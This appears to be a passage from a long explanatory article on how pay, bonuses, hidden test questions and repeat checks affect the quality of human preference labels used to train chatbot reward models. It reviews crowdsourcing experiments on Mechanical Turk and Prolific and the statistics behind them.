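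The most striking result in the study concerns what happens when a company combines such ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of equally many of their ratings, picked at random}}$$

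They then repeatedly drew groups of five annotators and classified a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority classification for 18.6% of prompts.

The appendix shows a more modest effect. It counts annotators as "highly inconsistent" if their inconsistency was above the median, which is half of them. Keeping only the more consistent half flipped the result for 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%. Keeping only the less consistent half flipped another 11. The headline figure apparently adds the two together, giving 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

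Some prompts would flip whichever annotators were removed. If 52 out of 100 people call a prompt harmful, a random half of them will have a majority for the other side a little over a quarter of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many prompts flip when they remove annotators at random. Li and colleagues had also chosen borderline prompts on purpose, so ordinary data should be less sensitive to removing annotators.

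The ratio has a more serious weakness, because it compares ratings of different prompts. For example, one annotator might rate five privacy prompts, ordered from harmless to dangerous, 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, with a variance of 800. Another might rate them 80, 85, 85, 90 and 90, with a variance of 14. If random sets of five prompts would give each annotator a variance of 800, the first has a ratio of 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues read as a sign of weak or missing preferences. The second has a ratio of 0.02 and looks highly consistent, even though the first may be the one who noticed the differences between the prompts.

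This also complicates another of their findings, that annotators with low ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take it to mean that unstable annotators are too permissive, but someone who puts every prompt in a theme near the top of the scale will also have a high average and a low variance. The 18.6% shows that the choice of annotators matters for borderline prompts, but not that the removed annotators lacked opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering them out would produce a better reward model.

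### No opinion, no effort or a bad question?

Asking people to judge exactly the same pair twice is a better test. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They chose the same answer again 68% of the time. They stuck with an answer they had first called "much better" in 34 of 46 cases (74%), and with one they had called "slightly better" in 17 of 29 (59%). With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance, but the researchers considered the weaker preferences too unreliable and used only the stronger ones to test their model.

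Liu and colleagues have a formula for this kind of test. If *δ* is the chance that even a careful annotator has no stable answer and in effect guesses, the rate of agreement between the two attempts is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{e\,(1-\delta)}{2}$$

Agreement of 68% means that *e*(1 − *δ*) is 0.36, but the repeats alone don't show whether annotators are careless or undecided. Annotators who always have a settled view but judge properly only 36% of the time would produce this rate of agreement. So would annotators who are always careful but have a settled view on only 36% of the pairs, or annotators who judge properly 60% of the time and have a settled view on 60% of the pairs.

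Liu and colleagues expect *δ* to be small, while Ghafouri and colleagues think that missing or unstable opinions are common. The disagreement matters for pay because a bonus may raise *e* but can't directly give someone an opinion. One way to test this would be to offer some annotators more for careful work and leave the pairs unchanged. If their repeated answers agreed more often, lack of effort would be at least part of the problem.

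People also seem to answer more consistently when they know what they are supposed to measure. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were, then saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the texts in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 19 of 24 cases for similarity of meaning and in 16 of 24 for overall similarity. This sample is also small, but repeating an exact rating is harder than choosing the same side of a two-way comparison.

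### Which errors pay could reduce

Four different things can make a preference label a poor guide to what a company wants to know:

| Source | Typical sign | What pay could do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Unstable answers, even on easy items | Reduce it, if pay depends on care |
| Real disagreement | Stable answers that differ between people | Nothing useful |
| Lack of expertise | Mistakes that experts wouldn't make, sometimes the same ones each time | Attract experts, or cover the time to look things up |
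| Unformed opinion | Unstable answers on unfamiliar questions, sensitive to wording | Little, unless more thought produces a view |

Bonuses are best aimed at carelessness, provided that trying harder at the task produces better work. Removing penalties for careful deliberation may help too. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that time pressure pushes annotators towards shortcuts, and suggest pay that doesn't penalise deliberation. Piece rates and the time limits on some platforms both penalise it.

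Real disagreement between raters becomes an error only when a company treats one side as correct. Li and colleagues have evidence that much of the disagreement reflects consistent differences between people. They asked GPT-4.1 to predict individual participants' harm ratings. Its average error was 19 points when it saw examples of the person's own ratings, and 25 points when it saw ratings averaged over everyone. If people had rated at random, examples of their own ratings would not have helped. Some of the improvement may only reflect how people use a scale, since one person's 60 can be another's 80, but a bonus for agreement would also suppress real differences in judgment.

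Annotators who lack expertise can do worse than chance. In experiments on a simulated robot hand, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that 60% of human preferences in one dataset and 55% in another contradicted the task's true reward, compared with about 50% for random choices. The annotators may have been judging something other than what the reward measured, such as how natural the movement looked. Paying them more for the same judgements wouldn't fix that, though clearer instructions might. For legal or medical answers, higher pay can attract people who know the subject, and paid time to check sources may help a generalist catch some errors, but neither works if the annotator can't check the facts.

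Pay does the least to improve answers when people have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" button, with no penalty for using it. But if "unsure" pays as much as a considered judgement, careless contributors can earn money fastest by choosing it, and if it pays less, honest contributors have a reason to invent a preference. A company could check for carelessness by mixing in some pairs where one answer is plainly better, since someone who is unsure about those as well probably isn't reading them.

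## Pay experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk

Long before ChatGPT, researchers randomly assigned online workers to different pay terms, though mostly for simpler tasks than judging a chatbot. Many used Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online market for small jobs. A requester posts a task with a price, and any eligible worker can take it. The requester then approves or rejects the result. A worker whose result is rejected isn't paid and gets a lower approval rating, which other requesters use to decide who may take their tasks. Requesters can also pay a bonus for approved work.

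### More pay, more work

In 2009 Mason and Watts, two researchers at Yahoo, published an early pay experiment on Mechanical Turk. According to a Penn Gazette report on a lecture by Watts, he shuffled traffic-camera photographs taken two seconds apart and paid people to put them back in order, which is hard when the traffic is barely moving. Each worker was on one of three pay grades and didn't know the others existed. The better-paid workers did more sorting but were no more accurate.

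Mason and Watts put this down to anchoring, the tendency to judge a number against the first one a person sees. They asked workers afterwards what the task should have paid. According to Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, the answers were consistently higher than the actual pay, and rose with it. Workers on the top rate also felt underpaid, so the extra money gave them no more reason to take care. Yin and colleagues add a simpler explanation. Good and bad work earned the same, so anyone who wanted more money did better to finish quickly and start the next task. (The Penn Gazette also mentions a bonus for accuracy that had no measurable effect, but Yin and colleagues describe the payments as fixed, so the experiment is better evidence about the level of pay than about bonuses.)

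Mason and Watts also compared a piece rate with a quota that paid workers only after they had finished a whole bundle of tasks. The quota produced better work for less money. A quota of tasks per hour, by contrast, rewards speed. But a bundle quota encourages care only if workers must be careful to finish the bundle, and an annotator can finish 20 comparisons by clicking at random.

### Paying by the task, the minute or the mark

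Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, chose a task in which even a careful worker can't be sure of the answer. Workers looked at graphs of a star's brightness over about 35 days and drew boxes around any dips that a passing planet might have caused. The researchers had added simulated planets to some of the graphs, so they knew where those dips were. They assigned 356 workers to three forms of payment, none of which depended on accuracy:

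| Payment | Hourly earnings | Seconds per graph | Boxes per graph | Boxes that were correct | Dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents per graph | $5.58 | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| 8 cents per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| 1.97 cents per box | $4.80 | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |

People paid by the minute spent about 60% longer on each graph than those on the piece rate, found more of the dips and raised fewer false alarms. Each graph cost about 4.6 cents instead of 3.3. People paid by the box drew 40% more boxes than those paid by the minute, and more of them were wrong. Mao and colleagues had suspected that this could happen without deliberate cheating, because someone paid for each planet may sincerely see more planets. A contributor paid for each fault found in a chatbot's answer might likewise see more faults.

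The software also limited the most obvious abuses. It made everyone spend at least five seconds on each graph, capped the number of boxes at eight, and ended the session after three minutes of inactivity. Without the inactivity limit, payment by the minute would probably have looked worse.

Unpaid volunteers had already examined the same graphs for a public astronomy project, Planet Hunters. About 66% of their boxes were correct and they found 52% of the dips, roughly matching the paid workers. Their accuracy also fell less on the difficult graphs. Some of the volunteers were keen amateur astronomers, and they used slightly different software, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of not being paid. It does show that interest in a task can produce careful work without payment.

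### Twenty spelling errors and an extra dollar

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tested whether it matters if extra pay depends on quality. They paid 1,000 workers a base of $0.50 each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 common spelling errors that the researchers had planted. All workers saw the same advertisement and learned their pay terms only after accepting the task, so better offers couldn't attract a different kind of worker.

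Some workers received no bonus, some received an extra $1 whatever they did, and some received $1 if they found at least 75% of the errors that other workers had found. Within each group, half worked on MTurk's usual terms, under which the requester might reject their work. The researchers promised the other half their base payment for finding a single error, and there was always one in the first two lines. This made six conditions. The table compares the average number of errors found with the result on the usual terms without a bonus:

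| Bonus | Usual terms | Base payment guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 1.5 fewer |
| $1 for everyone | 1.3 more | About the same as the baseline |
| $1 for finding 75% | 1.3 more | No significant change from the usual terms |

On the usual terms, workers found about 1.3 more errors, or 6.5% of the errors planted, with either the quality bonus or the unconditional dollar. The quality bonus was cheaper because only about half the workers earned it. Average pay was $0.97 with the quality bonus and $1.50 with the unconditional dollar. Each additional error found therefore cost about $0.36 with the bonus and $0.77 with the unconditional dollar.

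The statistical evidence from this first experiment is fairly weak. Ho and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a change only in the expected direction, and obtained p-values of 0.042 for the quality bonus and 0.036 for the unconditional one. Two-sided tests would roughly double both p-values, to above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Later experiments in the same paper found effects in the same direction, which makes the result easier to believe.

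### How much to offer, and for what

In the next experiment, 585 workers did the same proofreading task, and Ho and colleagues varied the share of errors workers had to find to earn the $1 bonus. Workers who had to find 25% of the errors that others had found caught 1.1 more errors than workers offered no bonus, and those who had to find 75% caught 1.2 more. Requiring all of them produced no clear gain, perhaps because some workers thought the target was out of reach and gave up.

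Another group could earn the dollar by finding five errors. Each article contained 20, so this was almost the same target as 25%, but the workers didn't know how many errors there were. This group found 1.9 fewer errors than the group with the 25% target and about 0.8 fewer than the workers with no bonus. They hadn't stopped reading any earlier, so they seem to have read less closely. If a company tells annotators exactly how accurate they must be to earn a bonus, their work may be only about that accurate.

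Ho and colleagues also tested the size of the bonus, offering 451 workers either nothing extra or $0.05, $0.50 or $1 for finding 75% of the errors. The five-cent bonus made little difference. Across the whole range, an extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more errors found, but the gains shrank as the bonus grew.

They then moved to a different task. Workers saw 20 pairs of images, ten identical and ten with small differences, and said which were which. This is the closest of these tasks to a preference label in form, because it asks for one of two answers about a pair. Ho and colleagues invited 800 workers, split equally between four offers:

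- $0.50
- $1.50, announced in advance
- $0.50, with a surprise $1 after the worker had accepted the task
- $0.50, with $1 more for getting 80% of the pairs right, also announced in advance

The surprise was meant to test whether gratitude explained the earlier results. On oDesk, a market for longer jobs, Gilchrist and colleagues had found that people hired at $3 an hour and then raised to $4 worked better than people hired at $4. On MTurk, the surprise made no significant difference. Both groups that received $1.50 did better than the group that received $0.50, and the group with the quality bonus did better than all the others. Someone guessing at random had less than a 1% chance of earning that bonus.

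### Tasks on which trying harder helps

The same one-dollar bonus had almost no effect on two other tasks. In one, 220 workers transcribed two handwritten passages. Some could earn the bonus by getting 90% of the words right in one passage, but they didn't know which one the researchers would check. In the other, 400 workers transcribed ten short recordings of people with heavy accents, and the researchers checked five. The bonus required 80%, 85% or 90% accuracy, depending on the group, and none of these thresholds helped.

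Ho and colleagues explain the difference with the idea of an effort-responsive task, one on which trying harder produces better work. They couldn't observe effort, so they used time as a stand-in and looked at whether slower workers did better:

| Task | What an extra minute went with | What the quality bonus did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling errors | 0.42 more errors found | Improved the work |
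| Comparing images | 0.17 more correct answers | Improved the work |
| Transcribing handwriting | No significant change | Little or nothing |
| Transcribing accented speech | No significant change | Nothing |

The bonus failed in the two tasks for different reasons. Workers without a bonus already transcribed 95.2% of the handwriting correctly, so there was little left to improve. On the harder passage, the bonus may have raised accuracy slightly, from 92.3% to 93.5%. Accuracy on the recordings was only 75.4%, but the workers had probably reached the limit of what they could understand. A generalist who compares two physics proofs may face the same limit.

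Ho and colleagues suggest that a requester run a small trial at a flat rate, plot each worker's time against the quality of their work, and consider a bonus only if the two rise together. This test is cheap, but it can mislead. Suppose good listeners transcribe a clip well in one minute, weaker ones need three minutes to do equally well, and all of them would improve with one more minute. The plot would show no relationship between time and quality, even though extra effort would help everyone. The plot could also show a relationship when extra time doesn't improve the work, since conscientious people may be both slower and more accurate. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison isn't causal, and it covers only four tasks.

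Requesters can't ensure that workers spend longer on a task by imposing a minimum time. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023), MTurk workers said they often wait and do other things until the minimum has passed.

### The fear of rejection

To explain why a guarantee of payment makes people worse at finding spelling errors, Ho and colleagues argue that MTurk workers treat every payment as partly a reward for quality, because they expect requesters to reject poor work. Andersen and Lau (2018) make the same point in *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*, writing that requesters check what they receive and that "Turkers know this, and behave accordingly."

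Ho and colleagues turn this into a formula. A worker chooses the quality *q* that gives the highest value of

$$U(q) = p\,P(\text{base}\mid q) + b\,P(\text{bonus}\mid q) - c(q)$$

Here *p* is the base payment, *b* is the bonus, and *c*(*q*) is the effort the worker needs to reach quality *q*. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses at how likely the requester is to pay. In the standard principal-agent model the base payment is certain, so raising it doesn't change how hard people work.

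Suppose a worker thinks that careful proofreading raises the chance of approval from 80% to 95%, and the chance of earning a quality bonus from 20% to 60%. Care takes effort that the worker values at 20 cents. The different offers then give these results:

| Offer | Expected gain from taking care | Worth 20 cents of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50, guaranteed | Nothing | No |
| $0.50, usual terms | 7.5 cents | No |
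| $0.50, plus 5 cents for quality | 9.5 cents | No |
| $1.50, usual terms | 22.5 cents | Yes |
| $0.50, plus $1 for quality | 47.5 cents | Yes |

Workers value their effort differently, so a few more of them take care with each step down the table. This would explain why the guarantee did harm, why a tiny bonus failed and why simply paying more helped. But it also predicts that a quality bonus will work better than an unconditional dollar, which was true for the images but not for the spelling errors.

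Another of Ho and colleagues' results is harder to explain with the formula. Among workers whose base payment was guaranteed, the reported averages imply that those who got an unconditional dollar found about 1.5 more errors than those who didn't, as large a gain as on the usual terms. If higher pay improved the work only because workers feared rejection, the dollar should have made no difference to this group. Perhaps they didn't fully believe the guarantee, or perhaps people work harder for a requester who pays well, whether or not the money comes as a surprise. The image experiment doesn't rule out the second explanation.

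Mao and colleagues found more direct evidence that workers worry about rejection. When they asked people why they had stopped looking for planets, many said they weren't sure their work was good enough. One wrote, "I did not want my HIT to be rejected" (a HIT is a task on MTurk). Uncertainty about the standard made proofreaders look harder when they didn't know how many errors they needed to find, but it made some planet hunters leave. The second effect matters more to a company that wants to keep experienced contributors, and it may explain some of data workers' frustration with unclear metrics.

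This unstated incentive may be weak for preference labels, because it depends on workers believing that others can tell careless work from careful work. An annotator who thinks nobody can tell a considered choice from a random click expects the same chance of being paid for both, so a higher fee won't make them more careful, and a threat of dismissal won't help much. Annotators may take more care over written critiques, which reviewers can check, than over scores.

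### Raises, cuts and very high pay

Yin and colleagues found that a change in pay can matter even when the level of pay doesn't. Each worker did two tasks of the same kind in a row, either clicking a button as often as possible for three minutes or finding five differences between two pictures. Each task paid one cent, plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for clicking more than 400 times or finding all five differences.

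The size of the bonus had no detectable effect when it stayed the same for both tasks. Workers offered 32 cents clicked no faster and found no more differences than workers offered 4 cents. But changing the bonus between tasks did affect performance. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 cents to 32 cents improved by 0.3 differences more than those who stayed at 4 cents. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 cents did worse by 0.62 differences than those who had been on 4 cents all along, even though both groups were now offered the same bonus. Workers given smaller rises spent more time on the second picture but didn't find significantly more differences.

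Yin and colleagues explain this with the fair wage-effort hypothesis from labour economics, which holds that people work less hard when they earn less than they consider fair. The first bonus sets the idea of what is fair, so a requester shouldn't expect much from a raise that workers don't notice. The results exclude about a fifth of the workers, who didn't correctly remember whether the second bonus was higher, lower or the same.

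Mercor's contractors noticed the pay cut when they moved from Musen to Nova. The picture experiment suggests that some of them would have taken less care, at least at first. But the experiment lasted minutes and changed a bonus for quality rather than an hourly wage, so it can't show how people behave after a month on the lower rate.

Very high pay can make workers rush, according to the survey by Huang and colleagues, which kept about 150 usable responses. One worker told them that extremely high rates "cause rushing in order to complete as many as possible" before others take the remaining tasks. The survey also suggests that high pay attracts spammers, whose speed forces attentive workers to hurry as well. These findings reflect what workers believe, and the researchers didn't measure accuracy at different rates. The rushing also depends on workers competing for a shared pool of tasks,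 so nobody would need to hurry if a company reserved a set number of comparisons for each contributor.

Good pay doesn't guarantee attention either. For *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*, Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues (2021) paid 564 of MTurk's most highly rated workers more than $22 an hour to answer a questionnaire, and 22.3% failed at least one attention check. That figure exaggerates the problem, because most of the failures came from a check that asked people whether they had been attentive enough and failed anyone who agreed instead of strongly agreeing. Only 5.5% failed the logic questions, such as whether they would rather eat fruit than paper, and 4.8% answered too quickly. Since everyone received a high rate, the study can't show whether lower pay would have made them less attentive.

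In Huang and colleagues' survey, about 73% of workers said a bonus would make them try harder, compared with 49% for higher ordinary pay. Some added that this was true only if they trusted the requester, since a bonus may arrive late or never. In the formula, a $1 bonus that a worker expects the requester to honour half the time is worth at most $0.50. Workers would probably discount a royalty even more, because it arrives later and depends on sales they can't predict.

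### Why the results seem to conflict

Bonuses worked in some of these experiments and not in others, but the experiments didn't all make the same comparison. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), Shaw, Horton and Chen saw little benefit from most of the bonuses they tried, which were three cents on a base payment of 30 cents. Ho and colleagues' five-cent bonus, also a tenth of the base payment, failed too. Yin and colleagues' smallest bonus was four times the base payment. It may already have drawn all the effort the workers could give, but the experiment couldn't detect this because it had no group without a bonus.

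A small bonus may even worsen performance. In an experiment by the economists Gneezy and Rustichini, which Ho and colleagues describe, students answered 50 questions from IQ tests. Compared with no payment, a large enough payment for each correct answer raised their scores, but a very small one lowered them. A common explanation is that a trivial reward weakens intrinsic motivation, the satisfaction people take in doing something well. Psychologists disagree about how general this effect is. Yin and colleagues mention other experiments in which very large rewards hurt performance, perhaps because they made people overreact.

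The kind of task explains more of the disagreement. Before the MTurk experiments, Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 papers on pay in laboratory studies and concluded that paying for performance helps when effort improves the result, as in memory and clerical tasks. Outside the laboratory, the usual example is the Safelite Glass Corporation, where a switch from hourly wages to a piece rate made windscreen fitters 44% more productive. Mao and colleagues point out that the company also discouraged shoddy work. A bad label is harder to trace to the person responsible than a badly fitted windscreen.

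The effect of base pay is less clear. Saravanos and colleagues list several studies that found no effect, including one that paid between 2 and 50 cents for a five-minute task and Andersen and Lau's, which paid between $2 and $8. They also mention one in which workers did better at $8 or $10 an hour than at $4. Ho and colleagues think earlier studies found no effect because the tasks were easy or the instructions made the required standard clear, while their own proofreaders had to guess what would be enough. This is plausible for some of the studies, but it is an incomplete explanation, because the extra dollar still seems to have helped when the guarantee removed much of the guesswork.

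### From spelling errors to chatbot answers

Comparing chatbot answers involves several tasks, and the MTurk results apply to some better than others. Checking two answers for false claims is a lot like proofreading, since a second reading or a search often turns up errors the first reading missed, so a bonus could plausibly help. Deciding which answer has the better tone may take only a moment, and an extra minute may not help someone with no settled preference. Judging a proof that the annotator can't follow is more like transcribing an accent they can't understand.

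Ho and colleagues also knew where all 20 errors were. Their test for whether a task is effort-responsive needs a measure of quality, which most preference labels lack. A company could run the trial on pairs that experts had already judged, or show annotators the same pairs twice and check whether slower annotators were more consistent. But experts can disagree, and annotators can repeat the same mistake. The bonus rule raises a similar problem. Proofreaders earned the bonus by finding errors that other people had found. This works because careful readers usually agree that "recieve" is wrong, but careful annotators may well prefer different answers.

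Since these experiments, chatbots have become able to find most spelling errors in seconds, so the same bonus today might mainly reward people for pasting the article into one. An annotator could earn a bonus for accurate fact-checking in the same way. The buyer would get more accurate labels, but not the independent human judgement it was paying for.

A bonus might not be worth the money even if it increased care as much as it did in the proofreading experiment. Suppose annotators judge 60% of pairs properly and choose at random on the rest, and a bonus raises the share judged properly to 66.5%, matching the 6.5-point gain in errors found. For closely matched answers, the buyer would then need about 19% fewer labels to be equally sure which one people prefer. But average pay per task in the experiment rose by 94%, from $0.50 to $0.97. At those rates the total bill would rise by almost 60%,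 so the buyer would do better to collect more labels from the same annotators without the bonus. To break even, the bonus would have to raise the share judged properly to about 84%.

This calculation assumes that annotators are equally careless in every kind of judgement. If they notice tone but don't check facts, buying more of their labels only makes the company more confident in a reward model that favours friendliness over accuracy. A bonus that got them to check facts could then be worth far more than the same money spent on extra labels.

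## Bonuses tied to hidden test questions

A bonus can reward careful comparisons only if the company can tell them from careless ones. One way to do this is to hide test questions, also called golden questions, among the ordinary tasks. The company already knows the right answers to these comparisons, and an annotator who gets enough of them right earns the bonus.

Liu and colleagues analyse bonuses of this kind in *How Humans Help LLMs*, the paper that treats careless labels as coin flips. A follow-up, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), extends the theory and reports a trial of test questions on paid annotators. Most of the researchers work at Imperial College London, and both papers have a co-author at Meta, which buys human feedback.

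### A contract, a choice and a check

Both papers describe the job as a game with three steps:

1. The company offers a contract that ties pay to the answers it will check.
2. The annotator accepts or declines. Anyone who accepts also chooses a level of care, *e*, the share of pairs they will judge properly. They choose at random on the rest.
3. The company checks *n* answers and pays what the contract promises.

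The annotator weighs the pay against the effort, and each step towards perfect care takes at least as much effort as the one before. The company weighs the value of better labels against their cost. Liu and colleagues compare the outcome with the ideal case, where the company can see *e* and pay for it directly.

Suppose that any careful person would answer the test questions correctly. An annotator then gets a question right whenever they judge it properly, and half the time when they guess, which gives a probability of (1 + *e*)/2. If the bonus requires two right answers out of two, the chance of earning it is

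$$\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^2$$

More questions leave less to luck, but the pass mark matters too:

| Care (*e*) | Both of two right | All ten right | At least eight of ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure guessing) | 25% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 6% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 81% | 35% | 93% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 60% | 99% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With two test questions, a quarter of the people who click at random collect the bonus. If it is worth 50 pence, a guesser can expect 12.5 pence, so judging every pair carefully earns only 37.5 pence more. Ten questions nearly eliminate lucky guessers, but a company that requires ten correct answers also denies the bonus to 40% of annotators who judge nine pairs in ten carefully and guess the rest. A pass mark of eight denies fewer of them the bonus, but it gives people who are already fairly careful less reason to improve. Going from eight carefully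 judged pairs in ten to all ten raises the expected bonus by just 3.5 pence.

### All-or-nothing bonuses and sliding payments

Adding test questions doesn't necessarily make annotators more careful. If the company asks 100 questions and sets the pass mark at 80, someone who judges 70% of pairs properly and guesses between the two answers on the rest has about a 93% chance of passing. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, they would need to judge 80% properly to have the same chance. Longer tests are more reliable, so annotators can safely aim closer to the pass mark.

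If annotators' care were fixed, wrong verdicts would become exponentially rarer as the company added test questions. But annotators who expect to pass comfortably have a reason to take less care, until failure becomes a real risk again. As the company checks more answers, it can move the pass mark closer to the level of care it wants, but honest annotators still face some risk.

That risk costs the company money. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators dislike uncertain pay, so the company has to offer more on average to make up for it. They compare two simple contracts:

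- **An all-or-nothing bonus** pays a base amount, plus a fixed sum to anyone who reaches the pass mark.
- **A linear contract** pays in proportion to the share of checked answers that are right. At 5 pence for each of ten questions, a guesser would expect 25 pence and a fully careful annotator 50 pence.

In each case the company falls short of what it could get if it could see care directly. Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for the bonus and 1/*n* for the linear contract, and that no contract of any kind can improve on the 1/*n* rate. Starting from 100 checked answers, the formulas imply these numbers:

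| Goal | Checks with a linear contract | Checks with an all-or-nothing bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the shortfall | 200 | About 320 |
| Cut it to a tenth | 1,000 | About 5,400 |

The rates describe how fast the shortfall shrinks, but not how large it is to begin with. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, the ideal arrangement is worth about 0.30 units to the company, and the shortfall under a linear contract is about 0.0123 divided by *n*. With 100 checks, that is 0.04% of the ideal value. Such a company would have little reason to care which contract shrinks the shortfall faster.

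The simulation also depends on a contract that few companies could offer, because it would require them to bill careless annotators. Its figures imply average pay of about 0.17 units for someone who takes the ideal amount of care and about −0.21 for someone who clicks at random. A company that can't bill annotators has to pay careful ones more or accept less care, so the linear contract costs more than the formula gives.

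In the follow-up, Liu and colleagues give a different reason to prefer the bonus. They argue that a pass mark gives the company clearer control because annotators will choose a level of care close to the standard the company sets, which a linear contract doesn't guarantee.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that annotators dislike risk. For an annotator who cares only about average pay, a linear contract based on a single checked answer would already achieve the ideal. Few people worry about losing 50 pence, so this simpler case may describe small bonuses fairly well. The rates would matter more to a contractor whose rent depended on the bonus.

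A company also needs to know how annotators will respond to an offer, which it usually doesn't. Liu and colleagues suggest trying several contracts in turn, estimating how much care each produces, and learning which gives the best value. They assume that an annotator always responds to a given contract in the same way. The picture experiment by Yin, Chen and Sun on Mechanical Turk casts doubt on this, because people whose bonus had fallen did worse than people who had been on the lower bonus all along. An annotator who has just lost a generous contract may respond badly to a modest one that would have worked well as a first offer.

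### Checking against experts or against the annotator

The usual way to measure an annotator's care is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the two agree. Liu and colleagues calculated how many pairs this would take on four public datasets, using preference scores from reward models, people or GPT-4 to estimate how opinion would split on each pair. Even if the expert knew exactly how opinion split, three of the datasets would need between 100 and 500 pairs to separate careful annotators from somewhat careless ones with reasonable confidence. The fourth, Skywork, would need far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner.

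For an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week, this could mean checking a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that can afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

Their alternative is self-consistency monitoring. The company shows some pairs twice and counts how often the annotator makes the same choice. It needs no expert, and it doesn't penalise anyone for having unusual taste. The following figures assume that experts are divided in the same way as other careful people, and that a careful annotator repeats their own choice 95% of the time:

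| Careful people who prefer the more popular answer | Careful annotator agrees with expert | Careful annotator repeats own choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 95% |
| 70% | 58% | 95% |
| 90% | 82% | 95% |

Someone who clicks at random scores 50% on either test. When opinion splits 70 to 30, a careful annotator beats a random clicker by eight points on the expert's test and by 45 points on the repeat test. The number of checks needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of that gap, so the expert would have to check about 30 times as many pairs to measure care equally well.

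In Liu and colleagues' model, the repeat test is better whenever careful annotators agree with themselves more often than with the expert. They consider this condition natural, and their main calculations assume that a careful annotator repeats 99% of choices. Lowering that rate to as little as 90% didn't change their main conclusion. But the ten people who repeated comparisons after three days for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made the same choice only 68% of the time. If they were all being careful, the repeat test would still be better than comparison with an expert on pairs that split 70 to 30, but worse on pairs that split 90 to 10. If some of them were careless, careful people are more consistent than 68% suggests, and the case for repeats is stronger. A company would need to measure how often careful annotators repeat their choices on its own tasks before tying pay to the repeat test.

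A bonus for consistency also creates a new way to cheat. Annotators can pass a repeat test without reading the answers, either by always picking the longer one or by pasting each pair into a chatbot that gives stable verdicts. Few would have a reason to do this consistently without a bonus. Test questions in which the longer answer is plainly worse would catch annotators who always pick the longer one, which is a good reason to combine such questions with repeat tests.

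### Choosing the questions

Crowdsourcing projects used test questions long before chatbots. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) cites a recommendation to make 10% to 20% of the items test questions, and says they can be used as an entry quiz or mixed in with the paid work. Its researchers put one in every set because an entry quiz can't detect people who stop paying attention later. Software could prove the right answers to some of their test questions by logic, which isn't possible for most comparisons of chatbot answers.

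Liu and colleagues set two requirements for test questions on preference labels. The answer must be nearly certain, because a question that divides careful people evenly can't be used to tell them apart from people who guess. The question must also look like the ordinary ones, or annotators will save their effort for the test questions.

To find such questions with little effort, they run a reward model over the whole batch and keep the pairs on which it is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model's choice matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time among the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. They recommend that experts then review the candidates. This review matters because even a few questions with disputed answers can deny careful annotators the bonus under a strict rule. If careful people disagree with the official answer 5% of the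 time, and the bonus requires ten out of ten, a perfectly careful annotator will miss it 40% of the time.

Liu and colleagues advise using from a few tens of test questions to a hundred. With fewer, annotators can more easily work out which questions are tests.

Test questions could also make an "unsure" button safer to offer. Liu and colleagues mention a payment scheme by Shah and Zhou that uses test questions to encourage people to answer when they are confident and skip the rest. Under such a scheme, anyone who skipped everything would miss the rewards for easy questions, and anyone who made up a preference would risk being wrong.

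### Ninety annotators on Prolific

Liu and colleagues tested the second requirement on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They asked 90 annotators to choose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were test questions. Each annotator received £1, plus £0.50 if they got both test questions right.

Half of the annotators had test questions that looked like all the others. In one of them, a user wants to make a former partner feel bad on social media. One answer advises against it and the other suggests posting negative comments. For the other half, the researchers added a line to the same two questions that identified each as an attention check and said which answer to select. They then compared people's accuracy on the remaining seven pairs:

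| Type of test question | Accuracy of people who got both right | Accuracy of people who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of test question identified people who did better on the rest of the work. Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary-looking kind does this better and may also encourage people to take more care.

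The evidence for either conclusion is weak. A gap of 11.1 points on seven pairs is less than one extra right answer per person. The two gaps differ by about four points, but chance alone would typically move that difference by about five if each person's errors were independent and the groups were as evenly sized as possible. With only two test questions, a quarter of people clicking at random would also end up in the group that passed.

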